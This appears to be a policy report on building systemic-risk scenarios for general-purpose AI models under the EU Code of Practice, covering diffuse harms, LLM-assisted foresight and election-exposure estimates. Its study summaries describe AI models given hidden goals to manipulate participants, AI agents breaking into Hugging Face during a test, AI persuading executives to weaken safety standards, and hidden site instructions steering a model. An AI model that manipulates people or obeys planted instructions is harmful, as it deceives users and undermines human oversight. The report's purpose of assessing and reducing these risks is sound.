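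Forcing a diffuse risk into an actor-and-pathway scenario is a mistake that could seriously damage the assessment. Suppose a model gives voters the wrong registration deadline, but its provider writes a scenario about a foreign group that uses the model to spread false deadlines. Testers would check whether the model refuses to write disinformation, and the provider might train it to refuse more often. Neither step would help a voter who asks an ordinary question and gets a wrong answer.

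Other parts of the Code count against this reading. For Measure 3.1, Samwald and colleagues suggest surveys and community consultations on how models affect people, including vulnerable groups, and Measure 3.2 covers evaluations of a model's effects as well as its capabilities. Neither measure requires a misuser. Measure 3.3 requires "state-of-the-art" risk modelling, but according to Jackson and colleagues there is no consensus on what the state of the art is. A provider therefore can't defend this reading by pointing out that the misuse format is the most developed.

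### No attacker does not mean no pathway

The format can also fit a scenario without anyone who intends harm. Touzet and colleagues treat threat modelling, in which an adversary usually intends the harm, as only one type of risk modelling. For example, an engineer can trace the steps from a cracked pipe to a flooded building even if nobody intended the flood.

The format fits the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, because the agents and their steps were identifiable even though there was no human attacker. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) applies SaferAI's approach to another case without a human attacker. Its scenarios describe how an AI system might persuade someone to make a decision that weakens human control over AI, for example by getting a chief executive to relax safety standards under pressure. The format fits here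 too, because the sequence of events ends in a decision that could be dated.

Many diffuse harms also have a clear pathway. The wrong deadline, for example, reaches the voter through a product. That case lacks an initiator, and perhaps an event that anyone would notice.

A scenario that follows only one pathway would leave out most of the harm from loss of trust. Uuk and colleagues cite research that AI-made fake content lowers people's trust in general, possibly without directly harming any one person. Some people may lose trust because they believed something false, some because they now doubt things that are true, and others because their friends have stopped following the news. Each of these pathways affects the others.

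### Stretching the format

A defender of the format can reply that the actors might be ordinary users, organisations that deploy a model or competing companies, not just attackers. The calculation can then include conditions such as a backlog or commercial pressure as changes in probability.

Critch and Russell offer some support for this. They sort societal-scale harm with a series of questions about the creators of an AI technology:

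- If no unified group is primarily accountable for creating the technology, the harm comes from **diffusion of responsibility**.
- If there is such a group and it didn't expect a major impact on society, the harm is **bigger than expected**.
- If it expected a major impact but no substantial risk, the harm is **worse than expected**.
- If it knew of the risk but didn't intend harm, the cause is **wilful indifference**.
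- If it did intend harm, the cause is **criminal weaponisation** or, where the creators act for a government, **state weaponisation**.

Only weaponisation involves an intention to harm, so an actor can be accountable without being an attacker. But the taxonomy is of limited help in choosing an actor, because Critch and Russell ask who created the technology, and a general-purpose model nearly always has an identifiable creator. The skewed summaries in benefit offices would probably count as "worse than expected", or as "wilful indifference" if the provider knew about them. That classification helps identify who is accountable, but not who initiates a particular refusal.

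#### Where stretching works

The benefit offices are a good test because they can themselves serve as actors. Suppose again, using invented numbers, that 400 offices each handle 1,000 applications from disabled people a year, and that the summary omits a helpful detail in 2% of them. In 70% of these cases the caseworker doesn't check the full file, and in a quarter of the unchecked cases the missing detail changes the decision. The formula gives 400 × 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.7 × 0.25 = 1,400 wrong refusals a year. If a backlog makes caseworkers skip the full file 90% of the time, the number rises to 1,800.

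This calculation is useful because it shows that checking matters and gives the provider something to measure. It works because the offices act separately, each file goes through the same steps, and the refusals can be added up. If one office stopped using the summaries, the total would fall by about one four-hundredth.

Even so, the total doesn't show the discrimination. At the 1% omission rate for other applicants, the same files would have produced 700 wrong refusals instead of 1,400, and the discrimination is that difference. The total also doesn't show whether 1,400 people were each refused once or 350 people were each refused four times.

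#### Where it hides the mechanism

Suppose the backlog exists because managers cut caseworkers once the summaries made reading files faster. The rise from 70% to 90% is then a result of using the model. An analyst who treats the rise as a background condition would attribute the extra 400 refusals to the backlog and underestimate the model's effect. Next year's estimate would also be wrong, since managers might cut more staff.

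A story in Critch and Russell has the same structure. Employers use an algorithm to predict whether applicants will be arrested. People it rates badly can't find work, some of them steal to meet basic needs, and the police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate. The arrests then make its predictions look correct. An analyst who took the arrest rate as a fixed probability would miss this cycle and treat the central harm as an input, even if the rate looked reasonable. The story is fictional, so it isn't evidence of how likely such a cycle is.

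Competition causes a different problem. In another of their stories, companies automate their management to keep up with automated rivals, which are faster and cheaper. An analyst could list each company as an actor and estimate its probability of automating, but if one company held back, its competitors would take its customers and the outcome would be much the same. In the hospital example, by contrast, stopping one of the 20 groups would prevent about a twentieth of the attacks.

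This gives a fairly simple test of whether the format can be stretched, similar to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's question about changing one agent's behaviour. If changing one actor's behaviour would reduce the harm roughly in proportion, and the probabilities would stay about the same as the harm grew, the stretched version is probably good enough. If other actors would cause the harm instead, or the probabilities depend on harm that has already occurred, the scenario needs a different form.

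### Choosing another format

Some diffuse harms are no more complicated than attacks. Logan and colleagues sort risk assessment methods into three tiers. The simplest cover direct effects, such as a tsunami that damages several bridges. The second tier can follow a failure from one system into the next, for example from the power grid to water treatment and healthcare. The most demanding also deal with feedback and behaviour that emerges from the system as a whole. Assessing wrong deadlines may need little more than the simplest tier, because the harm to each voter is direct and the difficulty is counting the voters. Assessing the overloaded supplier requires methods that can follow a cascade, and assessing the shrinking number of caseworkers requires methods that can deal with feedback.

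One risk may need more than one format. Harm to an election could come from a group that spreads false deadlines on purpose and from ordinary errors, and a scenario for one would cover little of the other. Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus at their workshop that the field will need several risk models, partly because different decisions call for different ones. If a provider has time for only one scenario, it should start with the feature that accounts for most of the harm.

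| Main feature of the risk | What the actor-and-pathway format would miss | Format to use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identifiable person, group or AI agent takes steps towards a datable harm | Little | Actor-and-pathway scenario | A group breaks into a hospital network |
| Many people meet the model's output in ordinary use | How many people meet it, through which products and how often | Exposure scenario | Voters get a wrong registration deadline |
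| A disturbance spreads between systems that depend on each other | Reactions that go back and forth between the systems | Shock scenario | Shared scheduling advice overloads a supplier |
| Organisations make decisions that affect people's rights | Who bears the harm, and how they fare compared with others | Affected-person scenario | Disabled applicants lose benefits because of omissions in summaries |
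| A quantity changes slowly and reinforces itself until it crosses a threshold | Probabilities that change because of earlier harm | Accumulation scenario | Offices cut staff until hardly anyone checks the full files |

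## Gathering possible consequences from experts, affected people and language models

A provider writing a scenario about a cyberattack can start from records of past attacks. Diffuse harms leave fewer records, partly because, as Smuha observes, the people affected may not know what happened. Providers writing about these harms therefore have to collect possible consequences from experts, people who might be affected and, more recently, language models.

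### The Futures Wheel

The Futures Wheel is a brainstorming method that needs only paper and a pen. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, describe how it usually works:

1. Write a use of the technology in the middle of the page.
2. Ask "if this happens, what happens next?" and write the answers around it. These are the first-order consequences.
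3. Ask the same question about each first-order consequence to get the second-order ones.
4. In the third round, ask what new risks and benefits each chain creates for the original use.

Three rounds are usually enough. Fröhling and colleagues tried a fourth and found it redundant because the chains had already reached consequences for society as a whole.

Here is a small invented wheel for the use "people ask chatbots when and how to vote", with one chain in each row:

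| First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people visit the election office's website | The office spends less on keeping the site up to date | Chatbots that draw on the site give more wrong answers |
| Some people get a wrong registration deadline | They turn up late and complain to the office | Staff deal with complaints instead of processing other people's registrations |
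| People ask party volunteers fewer questions | Parties recruit fewer volunteers | Fewer people are around to correct a chatbot's mistakes |

The main reason to use the wheel is to find chains of consequences like the one in the first row, where chatbots weaken the source they depend on. Most people asked what could go wrong with chatbots and elections would think of a chatbot giving the wrong deadline, and would be less likely to think of this chain.

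A futures wheel produces candidates for a scenario but gives no reason to believe them, because each step only has to sound plausible on its own. If each of the three steps in a chain has a 30% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a less than 3% chance of happening, but on paper it looks as convincing as any other.

### Running the wheel with language models

Fröhling and colleagues tested whether language models could do this brainstorming. They chose four AI uses at different stages of development: a chatbot companion for lonely people, a soft toy that answers children's questions about science, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a concept for an app that would match people seeking assisted dying with providers.

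Each run used six "agents", separate copies of OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 mini. Each had a one-word attitude to AI, ranging from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic", and went through the three rounds without seeing the others' answers. The attitudes mattered because in a pilot without them, more than 90% of the third-round consequences were risks and hardly any were benefits. The agents then sorted their own consequences into risks and benefits, and another model removed the duplicates.

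Fröhling and colleagues ran this process 30 times for each use. An average run produced between 86 consequences (for the toy) and 110 (for the griefbot). The agents classed 32 of the toy's consequences and 58 of the griefbot's as risks, and removing duplicates left 27 and 47. When they pooled the runs, the number of different risks levelled off after about 20 runs.

For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople went through the same three rounds individually. The experts included teachers for the toy, psychologists for the griefbot, and doctors and nurses for the assisted dying app. Of the 84 participants, 48 worked without AI help and 36 could ask a chatbot for suggestions. Six experts typically came up with 7 to 17 risks for a use without help, and 23 to 32 with the chatbot.

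Another 290 people with relevant jobs, such as developers, designers and lawyers, then rated the risks without knowing where they came from. They judged 103 of the 110 agent-generated risks to be systemic, or about 93%. The researchers also interviewed seven specialists, who judged about 75% to be systemic. On five-point scales, the agents' risks averaged between 3.57 and 3.84 for likelihood, depending on the use, and between 3.51 and 3.70 for severity.

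People's own lists were usually less systemic. The share was lowest, at 12%, for psychologists who worked on the griefbot without AI help, and it reached 100% only for the doctors and nurses who worked on the assisted dying app without it. The paper's appendix compares the average ratings for three of the uses:

| AI use | Who produced the risks | Ratings calling the risk systemic | Likelihood (1–5) | Severity (1–5) |
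|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | Agents | 86% | 3.79 | 3.69 |
| Toy | People alone | 68% | 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Toy | People with AI help | 54% | 3.46 | 3.26 |
| Griefbot | Agents | 78% | 3.71 | 3.68 |
| Griefbot | People alone | 52% | 3.12 | 3.40 |
| Griefbot | People with AI help | 66% | 3.75 | 3.45 |
| Assisted dying app | Agents | 78% | 3.79 | 3.78 |
| Assisted dying app | People alone | 63% | 3.81 | 3.54 |
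| Assisted dying app | People with AI help | 63% | 3.69 | 3.47 |

The paper reports this comparison inconsistently. According to its main text, raters found people's risks more likely and more severe. In the appendix, the agents' risks are rated more severe in every case, but always by less than half a point, and neither group's risks are consistently rated more likely. For the griefbot risks that people listed with AI help, the text gives the systemic share as 43% and the main chart gives it as 24%. The gap in systemic scope is the most reliable of these results because it appears in nearly all the figures.

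### How much the ratings are worth

Even that result comes partly from the instructions. The agents' third-round prompt included a definition of a systemic consequence, adapted from the EU's, and a request for several such consequences per chain. A model that follows instructions well will produce sentences that fit the definition.

Wording probably contributed too. One risk the agents listed for the toy was "Critical thinking skills decline systemically among youth", leading to less innovation and weaker democratic participation. An expert with AI help wrote "Children struggle to develop critical thinking". The worry is the same, and the first sentence gives no more evidence that it would happen on a large scale. A rater who sees only the sentence describing each risk may well call the first systemic and hesitate over the second.

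The ratings are opinions about things that have not happened. An average likelihood of 3.8 means that raters leaned towards "likely", but nobody can convert it into a probability or check it against outcomes. A provider could use these ratings to decide what to look into first, but not to estimate the risk under Measure 3.4 of the Code.

The study also concerns applications rather than models, which are the Code's subject. Fröhling and colleagues acknowledge that the same application may pose very different risks with a frontier model than with a weaker one. A model provider therefore has to start from uses that its model makes possible or much more common, and check whether an older model would also have led to each consequence. Otherwise it will collect many risks that fail the specificity test.

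The agents produced no environmental risks for any of the four uses. Using a small model doesn't fully explain this gap, because in a trial GPT-5 listed about 50% more consequences but still almost no environmental ones.

The seven specialists added 19 risks. One asked what would happen if a child told the toy about abuse and the message never reached a school or the police. Others thought of children grieving for a discontinued toy, and of a grey market in drugs for assisted dying. These are more specific than most of the agents' risks, and a writer could build a scenario around any of them.

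### Asking people to write stories

Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning starts from people's own accounts of how a technology might affect their lives. In *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026) propose it as a complement to existing risk assessments, and they think risk assessment should go beyond compliance and checklists. The *Guidebook on Scenario-Based Sociotechnical Envisioning* gives the aim as imagining possible outcomes that can guide present decisions, rather than predicting the future accurately.

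Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger explain their procedure in an earlier paper, *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI* (2024). They recruit a mix of people who develop generative AI, people who use it professionally, and ordinary users, including members of marginalised groups. In a survey or workshop, each participant reads about what the technology can and can't do, how it is developing and what makes a good story, then writes on their own a short story about its future effects. Afterwards, participants may have to explain the values behind the story, suggest ways to prevent the harm or judge an existing policy proposal.

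The researchers then code the stories by marking each passage that describes an effect, grouping similar effects into themes and working out how the themes relate. They can count how often each effect appears in the stories and, with a large enough sample, check whether some groups mention it more than others. They also keep quotations so readers can see what an effect would mean in someone's life.

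One of the group's studies, on generative AI in the news, listed 50 effects under ten themes, including work, education, security and social cohesion. A writer can use such a list to check a set of scenarios for omissions.

Kieslich and colleagues discuss several objections:

- **The stories give no standard metrics.** They agree, and want the method to add to quantitative assessments rather than replace them. They argue that some effects, such as those on human rights, are hard to measure, and that a search for numbers can strip out the context. They also doubt that companies will adopt the method widely unless policymakers require it.
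- **It is expensive.** Researchers have to pay participants and spend a lot of time on coding. Kieslich and colleagues reply that protecting people from harm need not be cheap.
- **Some groups will still be missing.** Members of marginalised groups may be unable or unwilling to take part. Building trust and involving researchers from different backgrounds can help, but they concede that the method can still leave communities out.
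- **The instructions shape the stories.** If the introduction dwells on fake news, many of the stories will be about fake news. They advise care over what participants read beforehand, which reduces the problem without removing it.

The last objection is most serious for a provider, because it would write the introduction to its own model. Kieslich and colleagues cite the worry that companies concentrate on the risks least disruptive to their business. An outside group could write the introduction instead, or the provider could publish its introduction with the results.

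If 60 of 200 stories mention job losses and two mention wrong voting information, more people thought of job losses, but job losses aren't necessarily 30 times as likely. A consequence that a language model repeats in many runs isn't necessarily more likely either, since the repetition may only reflect how often people have written about it.

### When a model writes the stories

Language models can write such stories too, but the results of an experiment with GPT-4 differ from those of Fröhling and colleagues on how broad the stories are. In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos first gave the model only the ten themes from the study on news and asked for ten scenarios on each. The model kept repeating a few effects. For example, nine of the ten scenarios about well-being involved mental harm, and none involved physical harm. For nine of the ten themes, the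 model missed at least one effect that people had thought of.

The researchers then prompted the model with each of the 50 effects, asking for three scenarios set in the United States in 2029. The model also rewrote every scenario as if a law based on the AI Act's transparency rules were in force. The researchers checked the 150 pairs and dropped 33. A group of 234 participants rated the remaining scenarios for severity, plausibility, the scale of the effect and how far it fell on vulnerable groups. They generally found the scenarios plausible. Judging by their ratings, the law would reduce harms to work and well-being but do little about social cohesion or security.

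This last finding is weak evidence about the law, because the model decided what the law would achieve in each story and the participants rated the result. The earlier finding is more useful. GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one might produce a wider range of consequences from a single prompt. But the breadth in both studies came largely from the structure around the model. One used a list of 50 effects supplied by people, and the other used six attitudes and three rounds to vary the agents' responses. Simply asking any model to "list the risks to democracy" is therefore a poor way to start.

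### How researchers have used scenarios so far

Researchers have less experience with these methods than one might expect from the number of publications. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) reviewed 59 papers from 2015 to January 2025 that used scenarios to explore the future of a technology. Forty of them appeared between 2022 and 2024. The most common purpose, in 22 papers, was to find out what people need or value. Only ten papers mainly tried to anticipate threats and risks, and only two used scenarios written by language models.

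People without professional expertise wrote or evaluated the scenarios in 64% of the papers. In the most common arrangement, researchers only consulted these participants, and experts alone had written nearly all of those scenarios. Participants had full control of the process in only five papers. A provider that shows finished scenarios to a panel of users may learn whether the scenarios seem realistic, but it will probably not learn about harms that its own staff never considered.

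The review covers the papers' aims and who took part. It does not examine whether the scenarios anticipated harms that later occurred, so it can't show which method finds the most important harms.

It describes some cheaper and more flexible ways of involving people. In about a third of the papers, researchers observed or listened to a community and wrote the scenarios themselves. Other researchers used storyboards for people who couldn't read, or audio for blind and partially sighted people. A provider interested in benefit offices could sit with ten applicants as they fill in the forms, then write up what happened itself, so that no applicant has to compose a story.

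### Choosing whom to ask

Each source tends to miss something different:

| Source | What it adds | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Many chains quickly, especially through laws, markets and public institutions | Environmental effects, local detail, and anything the prompt steers them away from | Very little to run, but experts need time to filter the results |
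| Experts in the field | Knowledge of how an election office or a hospital works, and of which steps are realistic | Harms outside their own experience | Specialists' time |
| Affected people | Everyday detail, workarounds, and harms that look minor from outside | Effects that pass through institutions they rarely see | Recruitment, payment, building trust and coding |

If a provider can consult all three, it should probably ask people first and a model second. Fröhling and colleagues warn that easily available AI suggestions can push people towards familiar ideas, but the specialists they interviewed said that a ready-made list spared them from starting with a blank page. If experts and affected people write down their own ideas before they see and criticise the model's list, the provider can get independent ideas and still benefit from the list.

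A small provider with only one afternoon could draw a wheel with two people who know the field well, such as an election official and someone who runs a voter helpline, then use a language model to look for gaps. It is harder to justify leaving out affected people when the risk concerns fundamental rights, since many rights assessments also involve consulting them.

### Removing duplicates and implausible items

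Software can remove obvious duplicates. Fröhling and colleagues started with one agent's list, then had a model compare each further list with it and add only items that didn't have "exactly the same meaning" as an earlier one. In one run, the process merged "Social support networks weaken" with "Traditional social support networks weaken globally" and cut the list from 27 risks to 25.

The test is too strict to catch every duplicate. The published list of 21 risks for the chatbot companion still includes a widespread decline in mental health that burdens healthcare systems, a rise in mental health emergencies that burdens healthcare systems, and a deterioration in physical and mental health that increases healthcare burdens. A writer would need at most one scenario for these, so each run probably produced fewer distinct ideas than the 27 to 47 "unique" risks counted.

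It works better to group items in which the harm comes about the same way, even if their wording differs. Items with the same outcome but different causes should stay separate, because the provider would have to measure different things. For example, voters might lose trust in an election office because its website is out of date or because it processed their registrations late.

For implausible items, the specialists' reasons for setting risks aside are a good starting point. They rejected a risk if:

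- it would apply to any AI product, like a data breach
- the technology could not plausibly cause it, like a collapse of social cohesion because of griefbots
- it was too vague, like "changes in family values"
- it affected individuals or families rather than society
- it was not clearly a harm.

A model provider should not copy this list unchanged, because two of its reasons for rejecting items are poorly suited to diffuse harm. A risk that arises in many products may be what the provider of the underlying model needs to know about, provided it also passes the specificity test. Diffuse harm is made up of effects on individuals, so rejecting an item because it concerns one voter or one family could remove the harm before anyone has counted how many people it affects. Fröhling and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their interviews and recommend working up from small, everyday experiences.

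For each remaining item, the writer should mark the weakest step in the chain and note what evidence would support it. In the first row of the voting wheel, the weakest step is probably that the election office spends less on its website when fewer people visit. A few calls to election offices could test this. If the offices must maintain their sites regardless of traffic, the writer can drop the chain and record why. If they base the budget on the number of visitors, the chain is a good candidate for an accumulation scenario, because each year's wrong answers could help cause the next year's.

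## Writing an exposure scenario for harm to democratic processes

A list of possible consequences becomes a scenario once the writer specifies who encounters the model's output and where. At a meeting of the Code's signatories on 27 March 2026, the AI research lab Transluce suggested a way to group harmful manipulation scenarios that can be used for elections. It groups them by context of exposure: a chatbot, a third-party application, an agent or disseminated content. The examples below are invented.

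| Context | Example | What the model's provider can count |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | A voter asks the provider's own chatbot which party fits her views | Conversations about the election |
| Third-party application | A news site runs an "ask about the parties" tool on the model | Requests from the site, though perhaps not what they are about |
| Agent | A voter tells an AI agent to research the candidates and send him a shortlist | Tasks, and the websites the agent visited |
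| Disseminated content | A voter reads social media posts that somebody wrote with the model | Very little, because the text has left the provider's systems |

Sorting by context lets a scenario omit a named attacker because the calculation starts from the audience. An exposure scenario multiplies the number of people by the number of encounters each has, instead of multiplying actors by attempts as an actor-and-pathway scenario does. A slanted answer has the same effect on the voter who reads it whether a foreign agency, an advertiser or a quirk in the training data caused the slant. The cause matters later, when the provider chooses a remedy.

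Chatbots can give slanted voting advice even when no attacker has manipulated them, as the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025 shows. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority found that popular chatbots vastly over-recommended two of the 15 parties, and that it warned voters not to use chatbots for voting advice. In a follow-up study on the municipal elections of March 2026, the authority found that chatbots recommended local parties much less often than national ones because they had less information about the local parties.

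### Election risks that still need an attacker

Some election risks depend on people acting deliberately. *How Has the DSA Performed in Protecting Election Integrity?* (Quaritsch, 2026) reports that intelligence services uncovered a coordinated campaign with more than 25,000 TikTok accounts during Romania's presidential election in November 2024. How many people see such a campaign depends on the organisers' budget, their skill and how quickly the platform removes their accounts. A provider writing a scenario about content spread this way should therefore describe the organisers and their steps first, and use the exposure method only for the last part, from the post to the voter. The same applies to data poisoning, where someone plants text online so that future models will learn from it.

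A company that deliberately biases its own chatbot is an intermediate case. The actor is identifiable, but there are hardly any steps to model because the company already controls the product and has an audience. Almost all the uncertainty is about exposure and effect, so an exposure scenario fits better.

The distinction also affects which part of the Code applies. The Code counts only "strategic" distortion as harmful manipulation, which suggests that somebody, or perhaps the model itself, is pursuing a goal. This covers a deliberately tilted chatbot, or a news site whose hidden instructions tell the model to favour one party. It probably doesn't cover the Dutch chatbots, if their skew was accidental. A provider would have to identify an accidental skew separately, as a risk to democratic processes. The AI Office seems to draw a similar line. Its €9.08 million tender for technical help,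 described in The EU AI Act Newsletter, has one lot for harmful manipulation and another for "sociotechnical risks".

In practice a provider can use the same exposure figures for both risks, but it needs a separate test for each.

### What to write down

An exposure scenario needs seven entries:

1. **Population.** Who could be affected, and in which election? "Voters" is too broad if the model's errors concern only postal voting or one language.
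2. **Channel.** Through which of the four contexts do people meet the output, and how many of the products run on this model?
3. **Frequency.** How many people use the channel, and how often? One question about a deadline differs from weekly conversations about politics.
4. **Effect per person.** What changes, and for what share of users? They might switch parties, stay at home or miss a registration deadline.
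5. **Direction.** Do the effects favour one side, or do they point different ways?
6. **Duration.** How long before the vote do the encounters happen, and how much of the effect remains on the day?
7. **Threshold for harm.** How large must the total be before the provider treats it as serious?

Writers are most likely to skip direction and duration, because a multiplication looks complete without them.

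### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A country has 50 million voters, and 20% of them consult a chatbot about the election. A net 2% of those users switch their vote in the same direction. The calculation is:

votes moved = voters × share who consult × net share who switch = 50,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 200,000

If all 200,000 people switch from party A to party B, the margin between the parties changes by 400,000 votes, because A loses 200,000 and B gains 200,000. If they vote for B but would otherwise have stayed at home, the margin changes by only 200,000, because A loses no votes. The scenario should therefore say "up to 400,000". If everyone votes, 400,000 votes is 0.8 percentage points, enough to change the winner only in a very close election.

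The word "net" is essential. Suppose 6% of the users switch from A to B and 4% switch from B to A. A million people have changed their votes, but the result is the same as if 200,000 had moved one way. If 5% switch in each direction, the margin doesn't change. A provider might still consider the switching harmful if false information caused it, but then its threshold should be the number of misinformed voters, not the margin.

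Direction is also why a shared model matters. Suppose the ten million users are spread evenly over ten products, and each product shifts the votes of 2% of its million users in one direction. If all ten products run on one model and inherit its slant, they move 200,000 votes in the same direction. If they run on ten unrelated models whose slants point in random directions, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical net movement is about 20,000 × √10, or 63,000 votes. A provider whose model runs most of the products in a country therefore has more reason to worry about a small slant than the model's error rate suggests.

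#### Who counts as a user

The 20% depends heavily on what "consult" means. Erikson reports that before the UK's local elections in May 2026, nearly 5% of voters had already used a chatbot to decide how to vote and one in seven were open to it. In the Netherlands, one in ten people planned to use chatbot voting advice in 2025. With the other numbers unchanged, these shares give quite different results:

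| Meaning of "consult" | Share of voters | Votes moved | Largest change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has used a chatbot to decide how to vote (UK figure) | 5% | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Plans to ask a chatbot for voting advice (Dutch figure) | 10% | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Invented figure in the example | 20% | 200,000 | 400,000 |

A broader definition gives higher shares. Two researchers at the University of Strathclyde surveyed 5,113 people in Britain, Denmark and Germany. mitk.am's *Եվրոպացի ընտրողները ընտրությունների վերաբերյալ տեղեկատվություն ստանալու համար դիմում են արհեստական բանականությանը* (2026), an Armenian news report on the survey, says that 65% of those aged 18 to 24 had used AI for at least one political purpose, compared with 15% of those aged 65 and over. Political purposes include checking a politician's claim, so it would be a mistake to combine these shares with an effect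 measured on people who asked for voting advice.

If older people are more likely to vote but less likely to use the model, a provider will overestimate exposure by assuming that voters use it at the same rate as the general population.

Better figures may have to come from the companies. At the Signatory Taskforce's July 2026 meeting, the AI Office discussed how information on real-world use could support systemic risk assessments, according to CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. For example, a provider could count the conversations about an upcoming election on its own chatbot and ask the businesses that build on its model for similar counts.

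### Evidence on the effect per person

The 2% is the weakest number in the example. Two large studies from 2026 bear on it, although neither measured votes.

#### Manipulation in three domains

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports on nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro. The paper distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers people facts and reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which gets around their ability to reason, for example by inventing a deadline or exaggerating a danger.

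Participants first gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. One group then talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. Another talked to a model that had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments instead. Everyone then gave their view again and could take a small action, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

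On public policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did. Among people who started on the other side, about 46% crossed the midpoint of the scale after talking to the model without manipulative instructions, compared with about 31% after reading the cards. The difference of about 14 percentage points is seven times the 2% in the example.

However, a move from 49 to 51 counts as crossing the midpoint, and many people may not have had firm views on the policies, such as tax breaks for private schools. Actions changed less than views. About 39% of the people who had talked to this model were willing to sign a petition, compared with 34% of the card readers, and the difference in donations was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers matched each petition to the participant's final view, so a signature shows commitment to that view more than movement towards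 the model's side.

Akbulut and colleagues' most useful finding for a scenario is that how often a model manipulates doesn't consistently predict how well it succeeds. They used another language model to look for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency, in the public policy conversations. The cues appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model with manipulative instructions and 8.8% of replies from the model without them. Yet on public policy there was no significant difference between the two in how many people changed their beliefs or acted. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while attacks on other groups were associated with more.

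A provider therefore can't estimate the effect per person by counting manipulative cues. Training its model to stop using them might make it less disrespectful of voters, which is good in itself, but the model might still persuade just as many of them by presenting only one side's facts.

The results also differed by subject and country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened fewer people's existing preferences than the cards did. This may be due as much to the cards as to the model, since the health cards were unusually persuasive. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US on nearly every measure. None of the three countries is in the EU, so a provider writing about an election in an EU country such as Poland would need local evidence or a wide range. Akbulut and colleagues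 do mention an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, in which AI persuaded voters in the US, Canada and Poland, mostly with relevant facts and evidence.

#### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuading. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the three experiments on politics, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic.

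| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, average of the first two experiments | 13.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and had eight hours of paid preparation. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but the AI still came out ahead.

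The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

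The length of a chatbot's answers matters in an exposure scenario, because a ten-paragraph answer to "who should I vote for?" leaves more room for persuasion than a one-sentence answer giving a registration deadline. A provider can measure answer length in its own logs.

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who responded about their political attitudes, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up, so the result deserves slightly less confidence.

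### From the laboratory to an election

It would be wrong to use the 1.9 in the worked example, even though it is close to 2%, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured points on a scale of agreement and the example needs a share of voters. The conversion depends on how many people are close to changing their minds. If voters were spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 100, with 1% at each point, a shift of two points would carry 2% of them over the midpoint. If most voters had strong views and only 0.2% stood at each point near the middle, the same shift would carry 0.4%. Party loyalty probably makes many electorates more like the second case.

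Another difference is that the researchers in both studies told the model which side to take in every conversation. Companies don't usually give their chatbots such instructions, and a chatbot with a slant may show it only on some topics or to some users.

Timing also matters because most of the effect fades. In the worked example, suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the ten million users have their conversations just before the vote and half about ten months earlier. The late users switch at the full 2%, which gives 100,000 votes. The early users keep a seventh of the effect, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found for attitudes, which gives about 14,000. If the 2% also came from an experiment in which the model always argued for one side, and in reality it favours that side in only a quarter of conversations, the total falls from 114,000 to about 29,000 votes, a seventh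 of the estimate before either correction. The margin then changes by at most 57,000 votes, or 0.11 percentage points.

Repeated use could raise the estimate again. People may talk to a chatbot many times during a campaign, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

Participants in experiments also differ from ordinary users. They had agreed to take part and were paid, and in the British study their political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this much attention is hard to get outside a paid survey, and that the effect may differ for a decision as consequential as choosing a candidate.

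### The sceptics' case

Some people doubt, with fairly good reason, that AI persuasion will matter much in elections. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards* summarises the report's findings that AI content can measurably change beliefs in experiments, but that there is still little evidence of it manipulating people at scale.

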